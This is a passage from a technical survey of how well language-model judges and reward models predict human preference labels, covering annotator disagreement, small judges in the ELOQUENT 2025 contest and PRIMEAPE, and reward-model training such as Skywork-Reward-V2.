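An accuracy of 70% can therefore be close to the best possible or well below it, depending on how often people agree. The same applies to results such as the 60 to 69% that *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports for reward models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on everyday subjective questions.

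One can find out where real data lie between the extremes by testing whether a majority vote predicts another person's choice better than a single vote does. A majority vote has no advantage on coin-flip pairs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports such a test on pairs of summaries, excluding comparisons on which someone was indifferent. Single labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common label of three labellers did so 77% of the time. That second figure would have been about 78% if everyone departed from the majority equally often on every pair, and 72% if all disagreement came from coin flips. The higher ceiling therefore seems closer to the truth, at least for these summaries.

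A similar check on MT-Bench is less informative. With ties excluded, labellers matched the majority verdict on 90% of first questions, close to the 89% that the formula for equal disagreement gives. But the majority includes the labeller's own vote, and with only two or three votes per pair, labellers choosing at random would also match it about 90% of the time.

The ceiling applies to predictions of a single person's label. A model that predicts the majority of many people could in principle reach 100%, except where people split evenly. Filtering also raises the ceiling. Accuracy on filtered majority labels is therefore not comparable to accuracy on single votes, even if both papers call it "agreement with humans".

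### When a model agrees with people more than they agree with each other

On MT-Bench without ties, GPT-4 matched a labeller's choice on the first question 85% of the time, while two labellers matched each other 81% of the time. GPT-4 could have scored higher without being the better judge. If 80% of people prefer the same response in each pair, two people agree on 68% of pairs, because each of them is sometimes in the minority. A model that always picks the popular response matches 80% of labels, which is 12 points higher, even if it detects nothing that people miss.

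"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" makes the same point with three votes, A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that answers A agrees with two of the three voters.

A fairer comparison measures the model and a person against the same standard. *HREF* (2024) collected four labels for each pair and compared each person with the other three. People scored 67.0% on average, and a method that used GPT-4 Turbo scored 67.4%. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) asked 468 crowdworkers to score single responses from AI assistants, with about five scores per response. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average human score much better than a typical crowdworker agreed with the average of the others. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was 0.58 for o3 and 0.32 for the crowdworkers.

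The researchers read some of the cases where o3 and the crowdworkers disagreed, and tended to side with o3. A model may therefore sometimes judge more carefully than people do, but we cannot conclude that from the alphas alone. The crowdworkers gave their own opinions. To show that a model predicts opinion better than people do, a study would have to ask people to guess what most others chose.

The treatment of ties can also make a model look better than people. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a judge model's internal activations, that reached 0.756 on MT-Bench, above their human-human figure of 0.646. They note that agreement between people does not limit a model's accuracy. Their human-human figure lies between the 63% and 67% that the original MT-Bench paper reports with ties included. If the probe's test left ties out, the right comparison would be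 with the 81% or 82% reported without ties, which the probe does not reach.

### Noise or real differences?

Some researchers treat disagreement as noise. They assume that people would prefer the same response if they read carefully, and that individual labels sometimes miss it, so taking a majority vote and discarding outliers makes the labels more accurate. Others treat disagreement as a real difference between people. If some readers want short answers and others want long ones, a single label leaves out the minority's preference, no matter how many annotators are hired.

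*Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the gap between users and experts to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, which is noise. It attributes the disagreement between the two experts mostly to prompts without a correct answer, where either response can be defended.

People also change their own answers when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that draw on stored information about a user, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called a response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Differences between people cannot explain these changes. The margin of error with 75 comparisons is about 10 points, so the study shows that this kind of noise can be large but does not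 measure it precisely.

Zhang and colleagues argue that annotators' preferences really do differ. They call a pair of responses diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had a strong preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each data set. A pair could have several causes:

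| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, and that annotators' errors play a smaller part. For example, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed what to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One response described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt. Both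 are sensible readings of the request.

The researchers assigned the causes themselves, after the fact, which is the weak point of the analysis. If two responses differ in length, length can plausibly explain any disagreement about them, even one caused by a careless click. When three of the researchers sorted the same pairs independently, their kappa was just under 0.6. Their list shows that annotators could have had good reasons to differ, but confirming this would require finding that the same people keep preferring short answers.

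Researchers can also look for real differences by comparing groups of people. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts in MultiPref, where two people from each group labelled every pair. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

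That result may reflect a real difference between experts and the crowd, but noise could also produce it. If both groups had the same tastes and each person departed from the majority 18% of the time on a two-way choice, two unanimous groups of two would pick opposite winners on about 9% of pairs. Jha's tests of three judges with 26 to 35 billion parameters provide better evidence of a difference. All three agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, so a judge's reported accuracy can depend on which group labeled the data.

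Most data sets probably contain both systematic and random disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, separates the two because a model can learn only the systematic part. For example, a model can learn that someone always prefers short answers, but not how their choices vary at random when they are tired.

### Predicting how people will split

A model could predict that people will disagree about a pair of responses, rather than which response they will prefer. Standard reward models are bad at this. Zhang and colleagues trained several from Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and tested whether a small difference between the scores of two responses indicated that people disagreed strongly about them. Their measure was the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random pair on which people disagreed strongly has a smaller score difference than a random pair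 on which they agreed. Guessing would give 0.5, and the standard models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when their training data included every individual label.

The researchers then trained a model that gives each response a range of possible scores, with an average and a variance. The averages predict which response people prefer, and the variances indicate how much people will disagree. A score difference below 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. The score ranges therefore give a probability for each label, and training moves that probability towards the share of annotators who chose the label.

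On MultiPref, learning about disagreement raised the AUROC to 0.615, while accuracy stayed at 66%, the same as for the best standard model. That AUROC is still too low to identify divisive pairs reliably.

Researchers have studied disagreement between annotators for longer with other kinds of labels than with preference labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the Learning with Disagreements contest, which began in 2021. The four data sets in that edition keep every annotator's answer. They cover irony, sarcasm, whether two questions mean the same, and whether one statement follows from another, but contain no preference labels.

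In one example from the contest, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four people rated the reply's sarcasm from 1 to 6, giving it 1, 3, 1 and 2. Teams could enter two tasks. One was to predict the share of people who chose each rating, here 50% for 1 and 25% each for 2 and 3. The other was to predict the rating each named annotator gave.

Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, won both tasks overall with a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They trained it on more than 40 data sets in which answers vary, and then on the contest's own data. To predict one person's answer, they put an average of 16 to 35 of that person's earlier answers into the prompt, depending on the data set. They combined these individual predictions to estimate how the group would split. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, also predicted individuals' answers from examples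 of their past answers, and came second overall.

Sorensen and Choi's model beat simple baselines by a modest margin on irony and a larger one on sarcasm. It got 28.9% of individual irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common label. Its estimate of the share of people who would find a reply ironic was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. On sarcasm, its average error for individuals was 16% of the scale's length, compared with 24% for the baseline.

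Training mattered a great deal for models of this size. Without it, versions with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters were all worse at predicting individual irony labels than always guessing the most common label, even with the person's past answers in the prompt.

A person's past answers helped the model more than details such as age and gender. Including only one past answer in the prompt raised the error on irony from 28.9% to 30.5%, and on sarcasm from 16% to 19%. Removing the personal details raised the error on irony only to 29.5% and made no difference on sarcasm. However, another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped its model, so it is not settled whether such details are useful.

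Much smaller models can also learn individual annotators' habits if they have enough examples. On the two smallest data sets, a BERT-based classifier trained on each text and its annotator's identity predicted individuals' labels best. Those data sets have only four annotators, each with several hundred training labels, and the tests covered 50 items each.

A model that knows the person giving the preference labels could exceed the ceiling derived above, because it could give different people different answers. It would still be limited by how consistently that person chooses. If people repeat their choice 68% of the time, as in the three-day test, and are equally likely to make a mistake on every pair, the best model would match about 80% of their labels. But the model would need a record of who gave each label, which researchers often discard. Jha had to leave out HelpSteer2 because the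 published data did not identify the annotators.

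## How do small models do when asked about five criteria at once?

When small models label a pair of responses on all five criteria, they usually agree with people less often than a predictor that always gives the same answer. This was true of all three small judges in *PRIMEAPE* and very probably of the winner of the 2025 ELOQUENT contest. But the results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. With a prompt that suited it, a 3.8-billion-parameter judge came within two points of the best large judge on English macro-F1.

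### The 2025 contest

The contest used 125 English prompts. A hundred were requests to a chatbot, such as how polar bears stay warm or how to sew a button on a shirt, and 25 were news articles to summarise. Five models from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Tulu families answered each prompt, and annotators compared the answers in pairs. Teams could develop their systems on 99 labelled comparisons and then had to label 1,248 others.

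For each criterion, a system had to choose A, B, "both good" or "both bad", so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. As a baseline, the organisers prompted Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, without examples or extra training. (Butenko gives the same baseline scores but attributes them to another model, GPT-4.1-nano.)

The winning team, VerbaNexAI, used a smaller model, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and did not train it either. *Prediction of Human Preferences and Explanation Generation with LLM* (Almanza-Gonzalez, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system finds the development items most similar in meaning to each new item. A second model summarises these development items, and the system adds the summaries to the prompt as worked examples.

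In *Evaluating the Performance of the Finetuned Quantized Llama 3*, Gunti and Rorissa (2025) of the University of Tennessee trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the 99 development items. To save memory, they stored the model's parameters at low precision and trained only a small set of added parameters. The third entry, the 110-million-parameter BERT classifier from Oslo, arrived after the deadline and was not ranked.

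The overview by Mikhailov and colleagues gives these accuracies on the test set, in per cent:

| System | Relevance | Naturalness | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerbaNexAI (1B, retrieved examples) | 45.91 | 30.29 | 75.16 | 94.15 | 39.42 | 56.99 |
| Oslo (110M classifier, late) | 51.12 | 44.39 | 80.53 | 83.33 | 10.10 | 53.89 |
| Tennessee (8B, trained on 99 items) | 39.98 | 33.01 | 38.62 | 48.96 | 33.01 | 38.72 |
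| Baseline (8B, prompt only) | 33.81 | 29.17 | 17.95 | 17.95 | 49.60 | 29.70 |

The overview states that the Tennessee team beat the baseline in every category, but its table shows the team scoring much lower than the baseline on overall quality (33.01% against 49.60%). Gunti and Rorissa acknowledge that their model did worse there.

Some of the teams' own figures also differ from the overview's. Andresen and colleagues report test scores of 90.95% on safety and 24.68% on overall quality for their classifier, and neither their paper nor the overview explains the difference. Gunti and Rorissa compare their test scores with a baseline score of 42.42% on overall quality, which probably comes from the development items because it equals 42 correct answers out of 99. When Andresen and colleagues ran the same baseline on those items, it got 52 right. If two runs of one model can differ by ten answers,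 99 comparisons are too few to tell similar systems apart.

### Did the winner beat a constant answer?

The winner's 94% on safety is less impressive given how often people called the responses equally safe. The next table compares the winner's test accuracy with the share of the most common label in the development items and in the English part of *PRIMEAPE*. That part has 1,242 comparisons and grew out of the contest, so its labels should be close to those of the test set, although *PRIMEAPE* merges "both good" and "both bad" into a single tie label.

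| Criterion | Winner on the test set | Most common label, 99 development items | Most common label, English *PRIMEAPE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 45.9% | 67.7% (both good) | 52.4% (tie) |
| Naturalness | 30.3% | 51.5% (A) | 46.5% (tie) |
| Truthfulness | 75.2% | 85.9% (both good) | 85.7% (tie) |
| Safety | 94.2% | 97.0% (both good) | 96.0% (tie) |
| Overall quality | 39.4% | 56.6% (A) | about 46% (A) |
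| Average | 57.0% | 71.7% | 65.4% |

On every criterion, the winner scores lower than always guessing the most common label. The comparison is slightly unfair to the winner, because nobody knows the most common test labels in advance and because merging the two kinds of tie makes a constant guess look better.

A fairer baseline, which any team could have built, would very probably have won the contest. It takes the most common label for each criterion in the development items and repeats it for every test comparison. On naturalness, that means always answering A, as the Oslo classifier did on the development items. By the team's own figures, the classifier scored 31.1% on naturalness in the test, slightly more than the winner. If the other test labels resemble those in English *PRIMEAPE*, the baseline would have averaged up to 62%. Its score would be a little lower because some ties in the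 test were "both bad", but that label was rare in the development items, at 2% for both relevance and truthfulness.

Annotators saw a difference in safety in only about 4% of English comparisons, so a system could get all of those wrong and still score about 96%. Almanza-Gonzalez and colleagues interpret the safety score as evidence that their system is good at selecting safe responses, but accuracy alone cannot show whether the winning system learned anything about the responses.

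The Oslo classifier behaved in a similar way. On 61 of the 99 development items, it answered "both good" for every criterion except naturalness.

The baseline had the opposite tendency. It scored 18% on truthfulness and safety, which is worse than random guessing, and Andresen and colleagues suspect that it was biased towards choosing A or B rather than a tie. This does little harm on overall quality, where ties are rare, and there the untrained baseline beat all three teams. Its score of 49.6% is still modest. Annotators named a winner in about 86% of English comparisons, so the baseline picked the right winner in at most 58% of those, while always choosing A would have been right in 54%.

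### What the teams' experiments add

VerbaNexAI compared several versions of its system before the test. The 1-billion-parameter model matched 48.7% of labels with four similar examples in the prompt, and 56.7% when the summarising model had shortened those examples. A 70-billion-parameter Llama matched 73.3% with four similar examples and 67.3% with four random ones. These percentages are consistent with a test on 150 labels from 30 comparisons. If so, the small model's eight-point gain comes from 12 labels. If the 30 comparisons were also typical of the development items, the large model's 73.3% is hardly better than the 71.7% scored by always giving the most common labels.

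The Oslo team also tried to improve the 8-billion-parameter baseline with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Accuracy on the development items barely changed, rising from 52.5% to 53.5% on overall quality and falling from 8.1% to 7.1% on safety. The training data paired a chosen response with a rejected one, so the model had no examples of ties to learn from.

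In a second task, systems had to explain each label, and GPT-4o judged whether each explanation agreed with the annotator's. It found agreement for 33.0% of the winner's explanations, 24.3% of the baseline's and 18.4% of the Tennessee team's, although the Tennessee team's labels were more accurate than the baseline's. The winner reached 82.8% on safety but only 17 to 18% on relevance and naturalness. Safety explanations are easy to match because the annotator's reason is nearly always that neither response is harmful.

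One of the Tennessee model's explanations illustrates the problem with ties. When comparing two answers about which brain chemicals L-theanine affects, the model rated answer A safer because A mentioned the limits of the research. That reason is plausible, but it concerns truthfulness rather than safety, and the model gave much the same reason for preferring A on truthfulness.

### Twelve judges in seven languages

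*PRIMEAPE* gives a better view of small judges because it reports macro-F1 as well as accuracy and tests each judge with several prompts. Mikhailov and colleagues took 20 of the English prompts, had them translated by hand into French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba, and collected new responses and labels in each language. After annotators rejected 245 comparisons, 2,205 remained, 963 of them not in English.

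Across the whole data set, ties make up 94.6% of labels for safety, 72.4% for truthfulness, 42.7% for relevance, 38.4% for naturalness and 13.8% for overall quality. The safety figure is high partly because the prompts are mostly everyday requests and annotators had to reject any comparison in which a model refused to answer. The data are therefore a weak test of whether a judge can recognise a dangerous response.

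Three of the twelve judges are small: Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows them beside Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two constant predictors. The first six rows give macro-F1 out of 100. All figures are equally weighted averages over the seven languages, and an unreadable verdict counts as an error.

| Measure | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Majority label | Always tie |
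|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 24.2 | 27.7 | 28.1 | 52.2 | 58.5 | 23.0 | 15.0 |
| Naturalness | 21.1 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 26.8 | 17.2 |
| Truthfulness | 19.3 | 25.7 | 21.8 | 50.6 | 53.2 | 29.4 | 27.8 |
| Safety | 15.8 | 19.1 | 8.1 | 40.0 | 46.1 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| Overall quality | 26.9 | 29.3 | 35.4 | 51.0 | 49.1 | 22.9 | 7.0 |
| Mean of the five | 21.5 | 25.8 | 24.2 | 46.5 | 49.4 | 28.3 | 21.3 |
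| Accuracy | 25.7% | 31.7% | 27.8% | 60.4% | 68.8% | 66.0% | 47.7% |
| Valid verdicts | 62.7% | 73.2% | 74.3% | 95.2% | 100.0% | – | – |

The small judges have less than half the accuracy of the majority-label baseline, and their mean macro-F1 is also lower. They beat that baseline on relevance and overall quality, but only slightly, except for Llama-3.1-8B on overall quality. Their worst results are on truthfulness and safety, where most human labels are ties.

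The averages hide large differences between languages. Here are the small judges' mean macro-F1 scores in each one, with the share of valid verdicts in brackets:

| Language (comparisons) | Phi-4-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (1,242) | 17.5 (52%) | 12.0 (31%) | 20.2 (69%) | 25.7 |
| French (103) | 30.9 (95%) | 34.0 (100%) | 29.6 (95%) | 34.6 |
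| Hindi (200) | 32.8 (83%) | 38.3 (80%) | 27.0 (63%) | 24.9 |
| Norwegian (174) | 18.7 (46%) | 21.7 (67%) | 26.2 (98%) | 25.7 |
| Spanish (86) | 19.7 (98%) | 25.0 (84%) | 26.5 (97%) | 33.4 |
| Urdu (200) | 30.3 (63%) | 31.7 (94%) | 28.7 (85%) | 26.5 |
| Yoruba (200) | 0.5 (2%) | 17.7 (56%) | 11.0 (13%) | 27.1 |

In Hindi and Urdu, all three small judges beat the majority-label baseline. Hindi was also the easiest language for the larger judges. The median macro-F1 across all twelve judges was 56.2 in Hindi, compared with 35.4 to 44.5 in the other languages. One likely reason is that the Hindi annotators rarely called a tie (2% of comparisons on overall quality and 2.5% on naturalness), so judges that rarely predict ties lose little in Hindi.

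Phi-4-mini almost never gave a readable verdict in Yoruba. The small judges' poor results in English are more surprising, because developers train them on English more than on any other language.

### Bad format or bad judgement?

The English scores are low largely because of the prompt. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three versions, which all ask for a verdict on the same five criteria. One has numbered lines, each followed by the words "selected response". The others show "A/B/Tie" on each line and expect the judge to replace it with one of the three, and they differ in layout and in how they describe the criteria. Mean macro-F1 in English, again with the share of valid verdicts, was:

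| Judge | Numbered lines | Bulleted "A/B/Tie" lines | Plain "A/B/Tie" lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 38.4 (99%) | 17.5 (52%) | 29.9 (100%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6 (99%) | 12.0 (31%) | 9.3 (21%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.2 (85%) | 20.2 (69%) | 24.4 (98%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.2 (99%) | 41.5 (99%) | 40.8 (99%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3 (100%) | 42.5 (100%) | 40.5 (100%) |

The main English results use the bulleted prompt. With the numbered prompt, Phi-4-mini more than doubles its score, overtakes Qwen3-32B and comes within two points of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also beats the majority-label baseline on all five criteria. Qwen2.5-7B's macro-F1 rises from less than half the baseline's to six points above it.

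The choice of prompt put the small judges at a disadvantage. The researchers used one prompt per language for all twelve judges and chose it by vote. Each judge cast one vote per criterion, which went to the prompt that scored best when only readable verdicts were counted. A prompt could therefore win even if it made a small judge's output unreadable half the time.

No single prompt would have been fair to all the models. With the plain-lines prompt, Phi-4-mini gave readable verdicts, but Qwen2.5-7B mostly failed to. Averaged over the seven languages, Qwen2.5-7B's macro-F1 ranged from 21.7 to 30.1 depending on the prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's varied by less than one point. Anyone using a small judge should therefore test a few prompts on labelled comparisons and check the best one on others, because picking the best of three on the same data makes the judge look better than it is.

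The models were also often wrong when their verdicts were valid. In Spanish, Phi-4-mini gave a valid verdict 97.7% of the time but matched only 29.1% of human labels, while the majority-label baseline, which always gives the most common label, matched 70.5%. In Norwegian, Llama-3.1-8B gave valid verdicts 98.2% of the time and matched 32.3% of labels, against the baseline's 64.1%. Across all languages, dividing accuracy by the valid-verdict rate suggests that roughly 43% of Qwen2.5-7B's valid verdicts were correct, compared with 41% for Phi-4-mini and 37% for Llama-3.1-8B. At those rates, all three models would have been far less accurate than the baseline even if every verdict had been valid.

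Much of this remaining error comes from choosing a winner where people saw none. People called 98.8% of the Spanish safety comparisons ties. Llama-3.1-8B gave readable verdicts on nearly all Spanish comparisons, but its macro-F1 on safety was 1.1, so it must have almost never answered "tie". Larger judges can make the same mistake. GPT-4o-mini and two 70-billion-parameter Llamas matched only 6% of Yoruba safety labels because they nearly always chose A or B.

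Small judges therefore fail in two ways. Some of their output is unreadable, which a developer can fix with another prompt or a verdict-extraction program that accepts more formats. They also fail to recognize when people see no difference, which is harder to fix, and listing "Tie" as an option in the prompt is not enough.

### One criterion at a time, or with reasons?

Mikhailov and colleagues found that small models did not predict labels better when asked about each of the five criteria in a separate call. This required five times as many calls, and macro-F1 fell by 0.2 points on average across all twelve judges. Separate calls did raise the valid-verdict rate for some models, from 73% to 94% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 63% to 69% for Phi-4-mini.

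The researchers also had the judges write a rationale of one or two sentences before each verdict. The effect depended on whether the judge handled all criteria together:

| Change | Average change in macro-F1, all twelve judges |
|---|---|
| Add rationales, all five criteria in one call | +1.4 |
| Add rationales, one criterion per call | −1.5 |
| Split into separate calls, without rationales | −0.2 |
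| Split into separate calls, with rationales | −3.0 |

The gain in the first row came mainly from the small judges. With rationales, their macro-F1 rose by 7.0 points on average, while six of the nine larger judges got worse. Part of the gain came from better formatting. The share of valid verdicts rose from 63% to 78% for Phi-4-mini and from 73% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B, but barely rose for Llama-3.1-8B.

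Formatting probably explains only part of the improvement. Accuracy on readable verdicts alone rose by 2.1 points across the twelve judges, but by only 0.1 points among the seven that reliably gave valid verdicts. So most of this gain must have come from the other five, which are the three small judges and two with about 70 billion parameters. A sentence or two of reasoning may help a weak judge compare the responses, but the newly readable verdicts might also have been easier ones.

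Judges wrote longer rationales when they handled one criterion per call (65 words on average instead of 33), but adding these rationales lowered their agreement with people, most of all on truthfulness (by 4.6 points). For a small judge, the best of these set-ups seems to be a single call with a short rationale for each criterion.

Reading a judge's rationale is a poor way to tell whether its verdict is right. In a check in English, Norwegian and Urdu, people read rationales without seeing the prompt or the responses and said which response each one favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they identified that wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct label from 2%. Someone who reviewed these wrong verdicts by reading the rationales would therefore usually find an argument for the wrong label, with no sign of a mistake.

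### How far the results can be trusted

Only one annotator labelled each comparison in *PRIMEAPE*, so nobody can calculate how often two annotators would have agreed, or how high a judge could score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro-F1 of 49.4 could be well below the highest achievable score or fairly near it.

The differences between languages suggest that annotators' habits affect the labels. On naturalness, annotators called 95.1% of French comparisons ties but only 12.8% of Spanish ones, although the prompts were translations of each other and the same five models wrote the responses. The French responses are unlikely to be so much more alike, so the annotators for the two languages probably had different thresholds for recording a difference. A judge without access to their earlier labels cannot infer which threshold to use.

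The sets for languages other than English are also small, and ties make them smaller still. On safety, people saw a difference in only one French comparison, one Spanish comparison and two Urdu ones, so a single verdict can greatly shift those macro-F1 scores. Each of these languages counts for a seventh of the average safety score in the main table. Isolated successes call for the same caution. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score of all twelve judges on Spanish naturalness, but that test has just 86 comparisons.

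Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing the gaps to language alone, because English has more prompts and older response models. The extra prompts do not seem to matter much, since the judges' average macro-F1 in English changed only from 32.2 to 31.8 when the researchers kept just the 19 prompts that all languages share. Hindi and Urdu also remained the easiest of the other languages when compared on the same 62 pairs. However, the researchers recorded only one output per judge and prompt, so some differences between prompts may be due to chance.

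The three small judges are also old by the standards of late 2026, since they date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models may do better at the same size. In *PRIMEAPE*, Qwen3-32B scored 46.5 on mean macro-F1, while Qwen2.5-72B, from the previous generation and more than twice as large, scored 38.6. A current model with 4 or 8 billion parameters might improve on its predecessors by as much, but *PRIMEAPE* includes no small model recent enough to test this.

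## How much does training on preference data help a small model?

The small judges in *PRIMEAPE* were only prompted, but training on preference labels can help such models a great deal. Before training, one 8-billion-parameter model predicted which placement of an advertisement people preferred no better than always giving the same answer would. After training, it beat eight much larger judges. Reward models with 1.7 billion parameters can now match the votes of chatbot users about as often as GPT-4o does. These gains are largest on comparisons like those in the training data and can partly disappear on new questions or on responses from newer chatbots.

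### Training a reward model

A reward model learns by reducing its Bradley–Terry penalties, which are high when its scores contradict people's recorded choices. It scores the labelled pairs in batches. After each batch, the training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average penalty, then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower that average.

Developers often train on the data only once, because a model that sees the same pairs many times starts to memorise them. They save copies of the model during training, test each one on labelled pairs they held back, and keep the most accurate.

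### Training a judge to state a verdict

A judge produces text, so each pair in its training data needs a text for it to learn from. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a judge that the company Atla trained from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The developers took 577,000 examples from 16 public data sets. Some were choices between two responses, and others were scores or yes-or-no labels for single responses.

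For each pair, the developers wrote a judging prompt containing both responses in random order. They used the recorded label as the right verdict and the opposite label as the wrong one. If the label was a tie, they picked A or B at random as the wrong verdict. A language model then wrote a short critique in favour of each verdict, giving every example a right and a wrong evaluation. The developers removed the 0.8% of right evaluations in which the critique did not fit the verdict. They left out the critiques in 30% of the training examples so that the judge also learned to give a verdict alone.

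The simplest way to use such data is supervised fine-tuning, which makes each word of the right evaluation more likely. Direct preference optimisation also uses the wrong evaluation. Its penalty has the same form as a reward model's:

penalty = −ln(sigmoid(β × (gain of the right evaluation − gain of the wrong evaluation)))

An evaluation's gain is the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become since training began. The gains for the right and wrong evaluations both start at zero, so the penalty starts at 0.69 and falls as the right evaluation's gain rises relative to the wrong one's. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Atla's developers combined this penalty with the one for supervised fine-tuning and trained for 16 hours on eight graphics processors.

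Many developers save memory with low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a correction that is added to some of the model's large matrices. Each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices, and only those are trained. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, this might mean training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Twenty-six million checked pairs

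The largest gains for small reward models have come from better data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of the pairs, a language model had written the prompt, the responses or both. The researchers kept 26 million pairs and used them to train reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers checked the pairs in two stages. The first covered fewer than a million pairs and ran in eight rounds. Language models described what a good response to each prompt would need, and annotators used these descriptions to verify a set of labels. The annotators had to look up facts with a search engine and could consult language models, but made the final decision themselves. The researchers then tested their current reward model on the human-verified pairs to find where it performed poorly.

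For every verified pair that the reward model got wrong, they fetched eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For a pair it got right, they fetched fewer as its confidence rose, from four at 60% to one at 90%. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The newly labelled pairs went into the training data for the next round.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs, and no people took part. A pair could stay if its existing label matched the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage. Language models judged the other pairs. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on human-verified labels alone and used it as a further check.

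The main test for predicting people's choices is PPE Preference, which has about 16,000 pairs labelled by users of Chatbot Arena (now Arena). The table also gives scores on RewardBench and its harder successor, RewardBench 2. All figures are percentages from Liu and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | PPE Preference | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3 | 0.6B | 65.3 | 85.2 | 61.3 |
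| | 1.7B | 67.6 | 90.3 | 68.3 |
| | 4B | 69.5 | 93.4 | 75.5 |
| | 8B | 70.6 | 93.7 | 78.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama | 1B | 66.6 | 89.9 | 64.3 |
| | 3B | 69.1 | 93.0 | 74.7 |
| | 8B | 77.3 | 96.4 | 84.1 |
| Same, with discarded pairs reversed | 8B | 79.8 | 97.8 | 86.5 |
| Skywork's earlier reward model (v0.2) | 8B | 62.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 |
| INF-ORM, an older reward model | 70B | 64.2 | 95.1 | 76.5 |
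| GPT-4o, prompted | not public | 67.7 | 86.7 | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | not public | 67.3 | 84.2 | 64.7 |

Even the 0.6-billion-parameter model predicts users' votes slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter one. With 16,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 0.7 points, so the 1.7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o are effectively tied.

Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in the Qwen3 series adds only 5.3 points. Starting from Llama instead of Qwen3 at 8 billion parameters adds more, 6.7 points, with the same training data. The Llama model's 77.3% may be close to the limit for predicting single votes. If two users agreed on 70% of these pairs, that limit would be between 70% and 82%.

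Model size matters more on RewardBench 2, partly because of its Ties category. Prompts in that category have several equally good answers, and a reward model should score all of them above the wrong answers without strongly favouring one. On Ties, the Qwen3 versions score 34.0 at 0.6 billion parameters, 48.7 at 1.7 billion, 67.4 at 4 billion and 72.9 at 8 billion. On mathematics, the smallest and largest are only about five points apart (71.6 and 77.0). A very small reward model may therefore pick the better response reasonably well and still strongly favour one of several equally good ones.

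### What the checking added

More data without checking did not help. In an experiment on an early version of the collection, 12 million extra unchecked pairs failed to improve on the model that the researchers had started with. By contrast, about 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of that version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to overtake the best earlier 70-billion-parameter one on average. (*WorldPM* also found that more data did not steadily improve predictions of subjective preferences.)

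Liu and colleagues also compared ways of checking in the first round, using the average score over several benchmarks. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, and filtering by people added 2.3. In a separate comparison, the benefit depended on what the annotators had to work with:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 |
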